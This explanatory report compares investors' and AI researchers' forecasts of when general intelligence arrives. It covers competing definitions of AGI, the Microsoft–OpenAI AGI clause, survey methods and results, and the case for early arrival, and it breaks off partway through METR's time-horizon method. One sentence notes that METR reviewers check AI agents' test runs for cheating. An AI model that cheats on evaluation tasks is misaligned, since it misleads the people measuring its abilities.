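# Why investors and AI researchers disagree about how close general intelligence is

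## Who the investors and researchers are, and what they mean by general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. People who study, build and finance AI disagree about when it will arrive, and a few think it already has. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasts for the research organisation RAND, reports that some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, while the median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047.

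Investors and AI researchers are both mixed groups, whose members have different jobs and incentives and often mean different things by AGI. A common account of the dispute says that investors have put money behind the claim that AGI is a few years away, while researchers and product engineers report fast progress but expect a longer wait. Forecasts from laboratory leaders fit that account badly.

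According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a small group of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines took up the term "AGI" in the 1990s. The field was at a low point, and most of their colleagues had given up on the idea. Musser distinguishes generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Much current usage doesn't separate the two, so "AGI" can mean a machine that does many things or one that outdoes everyone.

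### Investors

Venture capital firms and other private backers buy shares in AI companies before the companies go public. They expect many of these investments to fail and count on a few to return many times the amount invested. Masayoshi Son, who heads the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is among the most outspoken of these backers. "AGI is coming very, very soon," he said in January 2025 at the announcement of Stargate, an AI infrastructure project. Hanna and Bender (2025), two critics of the industry, open their essay *The Myth of AGI* with this quote.

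Public-market investors manage pension funds, mutual funds and hedge funds that own shares in listed companies such as Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. They can sell on any trading day, and their clients compare their results with the wider market every quarter or year.

Bondholders lend money at a fixed rate of interest, here mostly to companies that build data centres. If AGI arrives early and makes the borrower very rich, the lender still gets only the interest and the loan back. If the spending fails to make money, the lender may not be repaid.

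Some technology firms invest their own cash. Microsoft is the clearest case, because it gains from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in several ways. It is a major shareholder and OpenAI's main supplier of cloud computing, and it also holds a licence to OpenAI's models and receives a share of its revenue (OpenAI, 2026, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*). Most of these arrangements bring Microsoft money whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

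### Researchers and product builders

Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Their staff see new models months before outsiders do, and many own shares in their employer. Academics usually work with models after release and have less to lose by criticising them. Product builders are the engineers, founders and managers who make or run software built on AI models. They may do no research, but they see how the models fail when paying customers use them.

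One person can belong to several of these groups. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is a well-known academic sceptic who calls the spending on AI "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close. He also built an AI company and sold it to Uber, according to R&D World. Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, works on the infrastructure for training its models and also speaks for the company, which needs outside capital. A laboratory engineer with shares is also an investor, usually with a poorly diversified portfolio.

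### Definitions of general intelligence

The most quoted definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into breadth, meaning competence across many kinds of work, and autonomy, meaning the ability to do the work without a person directing each step. Sarma and colleagues point out that the wording leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". Their own definition is slightly less demanding. It requires performance at or above the human level, so a system that only equalled people would meet their definition but not the charter's.

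OpenAI has also used a looser definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work or autonomy. It appears in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* and was the definition in use when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that he would leave readers to decide whether Astra qualified, and added "I think we're there", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, presents this as his personal belief, and OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

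Earlier in 2026 Brockman had put himself "70 to 80%" of the way there, and he described the goal more specifically. R&D World quotes him as expecting an AGI that would "still be jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. It would count as general because it would have a minimum level of competence "almost for any intellectual task of how you use your computer". This definition does not cover physical work.

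Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, used a much less demanding definition in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input) that creates a viral app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. His remark is therefore compatible with a forecast that AGI, defined more strictly, will arrive in 2045.

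Forecasters need a definition of general intelligence that they can score. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and practised amateur forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a demanding standard, requiring AI to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has one question on "weakly general" AI and a harder one on the first general AI system. Each resolves on a list of concrete criteria, and only the harder question includes robotics. Sarma and colleagues observe that a platform has to narrow its definition to make it verifiable. A narrower definition is easier to meet, which probably makes Metaculus dates earlier than those from surveys with broader wordings.

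Academic definitions vary as much. The RAND review uses "high-level machine intelligence", the usual term in surveys of researchers, in two senses: machines that outperform people at every task, and machines that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Language models drafted most of that review and its human authors checked it, but the term's meaning varies elsewhere too. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), divide human cognition into ten domains, adapt tests from psychology for each, and report a percentage instead of a yes-or-no verdict. By their measure, GPT-4 reached 27 per cent and GPT-5 reached 57 per cent, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

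Other researchers care less about human parity than about how a system learns. Joscha Bach, an early user of the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should need far less text and computing power than today's models. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do.

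A separate term, transformative AI, means AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, whatever its inner design. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, set the threshold at a change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. A system could meet a modest definition of AGI and have no such effect for years.

Hanna and Bender are more critical of this variety, and argue that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people who claim to be building it. Their argument has some force when an executive chooses the definition and then announces that his own product meets it. It applies less well to the Forecasting Research Institute's standard or the ten-domain test, because neither makes success easy to declare. Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute either, since Sarma and colleagues find that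 people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions when the definition is fixed.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

For several years, a great deal of money depended on one definition of AGI. Under Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2019, when OpenAI offered to license its "pre-AGI technologies" and the only definition of where "pre-AGI" ended was in its charter.

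The charter was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had used a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test measured the ability to make a profit rather than intelligence, so a very profitable chatbot could have met it.

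Less depended on a declaration of AGI after October 2025, when OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would run through 2032, even for models built after AGI. An independent expert panel would also have to verify any declaration. AGI would still end the exclusivity of Microsoft's rights, as well as the exclusive hold of its cloud service, Azure, on OpenAI's API (the interface through which other software calls the models). Microsoft's rights to research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

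On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement contains no test for AGI, and no current contractual definition is public. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, though he is inferring that from a short public summary, not the contract. Brockman has since supported that reading. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of his answer when a reporter asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He said that no contractual trigger depended on the term any longer and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

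### One model under each definition

The table gives the likely verdict under each definition on an imaginary model. The model is excellent at mathematics and code, but it cannot do physical work and is weak at continual learning, the lasting improvement from experience that an employer expects of a new hire.

| Definition | Is the model AGI? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | Mathematics and code are a small part of paid work, and a worker that does not learn needs supervision |
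| Brockman's "jagged" AGI | Possibly | Physical work does not count; the model must still reach the floor on nearly all other computer tasks |
| Huang's billion-dollar app | Yes, if an app succeeds | Coding skill may be enough for a short-lived product |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | Some non-physical occupations depend on learning in the job, and the standard covers every one |
| Metaculus, weaker question | Uncertain | No robotics; the result depends on the particular tests listed |
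| Metaculus, harder question | No | Robotics |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Partly | High marks in mathematics, low marks for long-term memory |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, 2023 terms | Uncertain | Profit, whatever the model's skills |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, April 2026 terms | No verdict | No published test |

The model's inability to do physical work matters under the charter and the harder Metaculus question, but under almost none of the other definitions. Its weakness at learning counts more against calling it AGI. Someone who had used the model for a month could call it AGI in Huang's sense but not in the Forecasting Research Institute's, without changing their mind about what it can do.

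### Terms of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release.

The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and rules for trying again in a test or product. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman said that AI work was "no longer just about the model" because of the harness. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

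A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In December 2025, the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. This does not mean that the model worked unaided for five hours or that anyone could rely on its results.

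### Timelines

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year AGI arrives. F(t) is the probability that the person gives to AGI arriving by the end of year t. The median is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5, and most headlines report only that year.

A predicted date for general intelligence is meaningful only if it is clear which event is being predicted. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The gaps between these events can be long. After US factories first adopted electric power, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Software spreads faster, so the same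 delay may not apply to AI.

Even when forecasters agree on what counts as AGI, a median date doesn't show the early tail, which is the probability a person gives to arrival well before that date. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a median of 2040, but Ana gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and Ben gives it 2 per cent. Each is offered an investment that pays 20 times the stake if AGI arrives by then and nothing otherwise. Ana's expected return is 0.25 × 20, or 5 times her stake. Ben's is 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 times his, so he should refuse. The break-even probability is 5 per cent, and the shared median has no bearing on the choice.

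Medians can also mislead because F(t) may never reach 1. A forecaster may think AGI will never come, so some surveys ask for a median on the condition that it arrives before some date, such as 2100. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of arrival before 2100, the conditional median is the year when F(t) reaches 0.4, half of 0.8. The ordinary median is later, when F(t) reaches 0.5.

Two people can also agree on how likely AGI is in each year and still act differently, because they stand to gain and lose different things. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Among investors, a bondholder who agreed with Ana about every year would still have little reason to pay for her 25 per cent chance. Early AGI would not raise the interest on the bond, and if it upended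 the borrower's business, the bondholder might not be repaid.

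## What surveys of the two groups show

Surveys are the most direct evidence on whether investors expect AGI sooner than researchers do, but pollsters rarely ask the two groups the same questions. They usually ask researchers when AGI will arrive, and investors about spending, share prices and economic growth. A fund manager who calls AI a bubble may still think AGI is five years away.

### Who took part

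AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

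The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers about the route to AGI. The media outlet Cybernews also polled 103 researchers on the subject, and the Romanian site Playtech describes that poll in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

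Bank of America polls fund managers every month, and Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* covers the November 2026 survey. Heath's *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* reports the results of an audience poll at Cerebral Valley, an AI conference in San Francisco. Robocap, a fund manager that specialises in AI and robotics, surveyed institutional investors and wealth managers, and Financial Investigator's *Robocap* reports the results. Deutsche Bank's *CIO Survey 2026* covers the bank's clients.

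Two more surveys asked different groups the same questions, though neither treats investors as a separate group. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about AI's economic effects. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises that work for readers of his investment newsletter. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares staff at Anthropic with American adults.

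The table puts questions about the arrival of human-level AI first, then questions about technical progress, then questions about money.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | 1,714 authors of AI papers | October 2023 | When could "unaided machines" do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 50% chance by 2047 |
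| Grace and colleagues, occupations | 774 authors of AI papers | October 2023 | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AI Impacts' next round, in Portfolio | 1,580 authors of AI papers in all | December 2024 | The tasks and occupations questions | 50% chance by 2042 for tasks, 2098 for occupations |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts and superforecasters, 264 of whom had also answered in 2025 | April–May 2026 | How likely is it that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists? If they do, in what year? | Experts: 80%, 2050. Superforecasters: 80%, 2047 |
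| Cybernews, in Playtech | 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | Does AGI exist, and if not, how far off is it? | Exists: 22.3%. Within two years: 24.3%. Three to five years: 19.4% |
| Cerebral Valley, in Heath | Over 300 founders, investors and others | 2025 | In what year will the expert committee in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement declare AGI? | Top answer: 2030 |
| AAAI panel | AI researchers | 2025 | Will scaling up current methods produce AGI? | About three quarters thought it unlikely |
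| Karger and colleagues, in Klement | 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters, 401 members of the public | Published 2026 | Which of three scenarios for AI progress to 2030 is most likely? | Broadly similar in every group |
| Sacher and colleagues | Anthropic staff and US adults | Published October 2026 | Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | Staff: 91% yes. US adults: 39% yes |
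| Robocap, in Financial Investigator | Institutional investors and wealth managers with $513 billion | Not stated | Will a tenfold rise in computing power deliver a breakthrough in what AI can achieve? | 96% yes |
| Deutsche Bank | The bank's clients | 2026 | Are you optimistic about AI over the next five years? | Optimistic on balance |
| Bank of America, in Mint | 169 fund managers with $461 billion | November 2026 | Are companies overinvesting? Will a large AI cloud company announce a spending cut within six months? | Net 38% yes. 52% yes |

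### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"). The two dates are 69 years apart, but they should be close together. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly.

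Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because both versions told respondents to think about feasibility and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all jobs, people who received the occupations version had forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Someone who has just imagined a job that is very hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

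Sarma and colleagues also cite this gap as a framing effect, but they describe the earlier date as a forecast for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. That standard is much easier than the one in the 2023 questionnaire and would make an earlier date unsurprising. The respondents actually gave the earlier date for a standard at least as hard as full automation.

The gap between the two versions is much smaller at low probabilities. Respondents gave machines a 10 per cent chance of mastering every task by 2027 and the same chance of mastering every occupation by 2037. An investor who cares mainly about an early arrival would therefore see a difference of ten years, which is still longer than many funds hold an investment.

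Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. Half the respondents received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and gave the number of years until each. For the tasks question, the group given years put a 50 per cent chance at 34 years (about 2057), while the group given probabilities put it at 17 years (about 2040). This 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

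Grace and colleagues combined these answers into one date by fitting a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers give AGI a 90, a 30 and a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2047. The average is 45 per cent and the median is 30 per cent, so one very confident person can make the group's date earlier when answers are averaged but may have no effect when the median is used.

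In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for the direct tasks question and 93 for occupations. This is modest support for the earlier date given by the tasks question, because each projection covers only one area of AI and assumes a constant pace.

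### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts has kept the main questions largely the same, so changes between rounds are more informative than any single date. The forecast for tasks was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The forecast for occupations in the same four rounds was 2136, 2164, 2116 and 2098. Both forecasts have become much earlier since 2022, and the gap between them has shrunk from 104 years to 56.

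An older survey makes the recent shift look less dramatic. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey also put the even chance in the 2040s, about a decade later and after the release of ChatGPT. The two surveys sampled different groups, however, so their results can't be read as a trend.

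Respondents may not represent the field. For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, then removed people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at frontier laboratories are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less in the venues it sampled from. If those researchers expect AGI sooner than others do, under-representing them would make the survey's dates later than those of the whole profession. Sarma and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction, since people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to make a career of it.

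Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate it because they misunderstand its method. The 2023 data give her some support, since most of the groups she and her colleagues checked responded at similar rates. But comparing response rates can't correct for people the survey never invited, such as laboratory researchers who no longer publish.

Researchers' forecasts also vary with their backgrounds in ways that have no obvious connection with evidence about AI. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

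### What an 80 per cent chance and a 2050 median mean

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median probability of 80 per cent that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050. This is a conditional median, so for one person with these views the calculation is:

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The panel also gave a conditional probability of 25 per cent by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.80 gives 20 per cent and 60 per cent. The same person would reach an even chance when the conditional probability was 62.5 per cent (0.50 ÷ 0.80), which is in about 2057 on a straight line between the panel's figures.

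The calculation is only approximate for a panel, because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median year. For example, three panellists might put the probability of AGI this century at 50, 80 and 95 per cent, and the probability that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 20, 50 and 90 per cent, in some order. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, as in the real panel, and multiplying them gives 40 per cent. But the median of the panellists' individual results depends on who gave which pair of numbers.

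| Panellist's chance of AGI this century | Chance by 2050 if it comes, first case | Overall chance by 2050 | Chance by 2050 if it comes, second case | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 20% | 16% |
| 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Median | 50% | 47.5% | 50% | 25% |

The median overall chance is 47.5 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second, even though the published medians would be the same. "Roughly 40 per cent by 2050" is a fair reading of the real panel if taken as an estimate.

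This panel gives later dates than the AI Impacts survey, which is odd because its standard is in some ways easier. It covers only non-physical work, and the AI may cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and required machines to be cheaper than people. But the Forecasting Research Institute's standard is stricter in one respect, because it asked about a product on sale that most of its panellists would accept as AGI, while AI Impacts asked only about feasibility. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of respondents and the form of the question.

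The same panel expects rapid progress well before AGI. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster put that date at 2028. Experts also gave, on average, a 70 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity, on a scale the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The panel's median views therefore fit the common account of researchers, in which they expect fast progress but a long wait for AGI. The forecasts also show why an investor can expect a great deal from AI without expecting AGI.

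### Choosing between scenarios

Some surveys describe several possible futures and ask people to choose between them. Respondents don't have to interpret a short definition of AGI, but their answers are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem with an earlier result from its panel. Its report originally presented 23 per cent as the probability that experts gave to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030.

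Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the panel, objected that panellists had answered a different question. The institute had asked them to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario most closely matched the state of AI. After the criticism, some of it from a pseudonymous blogger called titotal, the institute reworded both the report and the post to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

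Two experts could both answer 23 per cent and still disagree widely about how likely rapid progress is. One might be sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens. That expert gives almost no chance to a world that most panellists would call rapid. The other might think there is a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will.

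Asking panellists for the closest match also makes their answers harder to interpret. If AI can do excellent research by 2030 but robots still can't manage a kitchen, a panellist might choose "rapid" because the other scenarios are even further from the truth, although several claims in its description turned out to be false. So the probability that a scenario will be the closest match is at least as high as the probability that it will come true as written, and may be much higher.

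Karger and colleagues also used three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Klement reports that the groups' answers were broadly similar, though AI specialists and the public were somewhat more likely to expect rapid progress and superforecasters more likely to expect slow progress. Members of each group also disagreed widely among themselves. Respondents also forecast economic growth under each scenario, and here the AI specialists differed more from the other groups. In the moderate scenario, respondents expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth. In the rapid scenario, only the AI industry specialists expected the economy to grow by more than 4 per cent a year.

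Klement attributes the specialists' higher growth forecasts partly to "talking your own book", a market phrase for praising what one already owns. The survey can't test this guess about their motives. The specialists may instead know more about what AI can do and less about how economies grow. Either way, an economist and an AI engineer could agree about the pace of AI progress but disagree about whether a data centre will earn back its cost.

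### Questions about money

Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers covers AI at length, but no question about AGI has been reported. Michael Hartnett, a strategist at the bank, wrote "Euphoria on boom & AI over". A record net 38 per cent of managers said that companies were overinvesting, meaning that the share who said companies invest too much exceeded the share who said they invest too little by 38 percentage points. Mint also reports that the net share of managers who held more technology stocks than their benchmark index fell from 37 to 12 per cent in a month, the steepest monthly fall since June 2006.

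The managers were also worried about debt. The Italian news agency Teleborsa reports in *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech nella misura più ampia* (2026) that 34 per cent named an AI bubble as the biggest extreme risk to markets, and another 31 per cent named a credit event at the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Thirty-eight per cent said a wider credit crisis would most likely begin in the hyperscalers' bonds.

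The Israeli newspaper Globes suggests in *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* that the managers may object more to prices and the scale of spending than to the technology. Some investors may have stopped believing in AI, as headlines about these figures can suggest, but the speed of the change supports Globes's interpretation. The share of managers who expected a hyperscaler to announce a spending cut rose from 30 to 52 per cent between October and November. Opinions about share prices often change that much in four weeks, but beliefs about when AGI will arrive probably would not. Even after the fall, more managers were overweight in technology stocks than underweight, relative to the index.

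Optimistic polls of investors don't show that investors expect AGI soon. Deutsche Bank found its clients on balance optimistic about the development and implications of AI over the next five years, but people can be optimistic about useful software without expecting AGI. In Robocap's poll, 96 per cent of respondents agreed that the largest American developers would achieve a breakthrough by applying ten times as much computing power to their models. Robocap didn't define "breakthrough" in its announcement or ask respondents for an AGI date. It also sells funds that benefit if investors become keener on AI.

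A person could consistently agree with both that 96 per cent and the AAAI panel, where about three quarters of researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Ten times the computing power may well produce a model that does something new and valuable, but that model may still fall short of AGI. The two results therefore don't show that investors trust in computing power more than researchers do.

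Researchers can also doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4 per cent said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 66 per cent said it already existed or would arrive within five years. These shares total 118.4 per cent, so at least 18.4 per cent must have given both answers. Some may expect the breakthrough within a few years, and a few may think it has already happened. The AAAI result is therefore evidence about how researchers expect AGI to arrive, but only indirect evidence about when they expect it.

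### One date for both groups

Of these surveys, the Cerebral Valley poll comes closest to putting the same AGI question to investors and people who build AI. More than 300 people answered. Founders were the largest group, followed by investors, and then by journalists and other industry professionals, such as product leaders and engineers. Heath gives only the pooled result, so we can't tell whether founders or investors expected AGI sooner, or by how much.

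The question's wording also makes the answer of 2030 hard to interpret. The organisers asked when the independent committee in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement would declare AGI, so respondents had to guess when the technology would exist, when OpenAI would want to claim it, and how quickly experts would agree. Heath took the answer as a sign of little faith in near-term progress, but admitted that the complicated procedure might have affected it. Because the companies changed their terms in April 2026, the committee may never make that declaration. Most interviews at the conference were about business, and Heath noticed that hardly anyone on stage discussed AGI, which had been a major theme at the first conference.

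If 2030 is still a fair summary of what the audience expected, the size of the gap depends on which researchers are used for comparison. That date is 12 years earlier than the 2042 date from AI Impacts' December 2024 round, and about 27 years earlier than the even-odds date for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. But it is close to the answers in the Cybernews poll, where two thirds of researchers expected AGI by about 2031.

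The Cybernews poll deserves less weight than the larger surveys. It is small, a media outlet ran it, and its definition is fairly easy to meet, since it requires performance at the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. It is also the most recent poll of researchers, taken the month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Some of the difference from December 2024 may be a real change of mind, but 22.3 per cent of respondents think AI already meets the poll's definition, so it is clearly not the one that AI Impacts used.

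### Laboratory staff and everyone else

The surveys show a clearer difference between staff at frontier laboratories and everyone else than between investors and researchers. In Sacher and colleagues' survey, over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers asked about their own jobs. There was also a wide gap on the question of a Nobel-level discovery, at 91 per cent against 39 per cent of US adults.

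Anthropic employees do unusual work, much of it with AI. Fifty-nine per cent of them said AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of American adults who use AI at work. Some of the gap in expectations may therefore reflect the jobs people have in mind. The gap on the Nobel question is harder to explain this way, because everyone was judging the same achievement. Both results come from one company's research on its own employees, and neither is a forecast of AGI.

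Interviews show a similar division among researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that AI would automate its own development and set off explosive growth. The sample is too small to measure the size of the difference, and the interviewers asked about explosive growth, which might not happen even if AGI arrived. Portfolio also notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of leading laboratories.

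These comparisons do not fit the common account of the dispute. Laboratory staff appear to expect more from AI, and sooner, than academics and the public do. Professional fund managers may be close to either side, since Bank of America asks them what companies should spend and which shares they hold, not when they expect general intelligence.

Differences within each group can be as large as those between groups. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance and another quarter gave 30 per cent.

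## The case for general intelligence within a few years

The people at AI laboratories and among their backers who expect AGI soonest tend to make the same argument. AI models can complete longer and longer tasks. Some of these tasks are part of AI research, so models now help build their successors. This should speed up research and bring AGI sooner, while customers pay enough for today's models to fund the next ones.

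Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he described a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, tends to give dates around 2030 and thinks current systems may need another breakthrough or two.

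OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, already thinks "we're there" on general intelligence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of building, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Such a system might fall well short of AGI as the company's charter defines it, but advocates of early dates care about it because it could do much of the remaining research.

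Masayoshi Son is the most famous investor who believes AGI is close, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has explained the reasoning in more detail. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He extrapolated past growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and added the gains from turning chatbots into agents. He then started an investment fund based on this forecast. The venture firm Sequoia Capital went further in a January 2026 essay, treating agents that can work for long stretches as AGI for practical purposes.

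### The length of tasks that models complete

The most cited evidence is METR's 50 per cent time horizon. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, averaging about five years' experience, to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results.

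The curve gives the probability p that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

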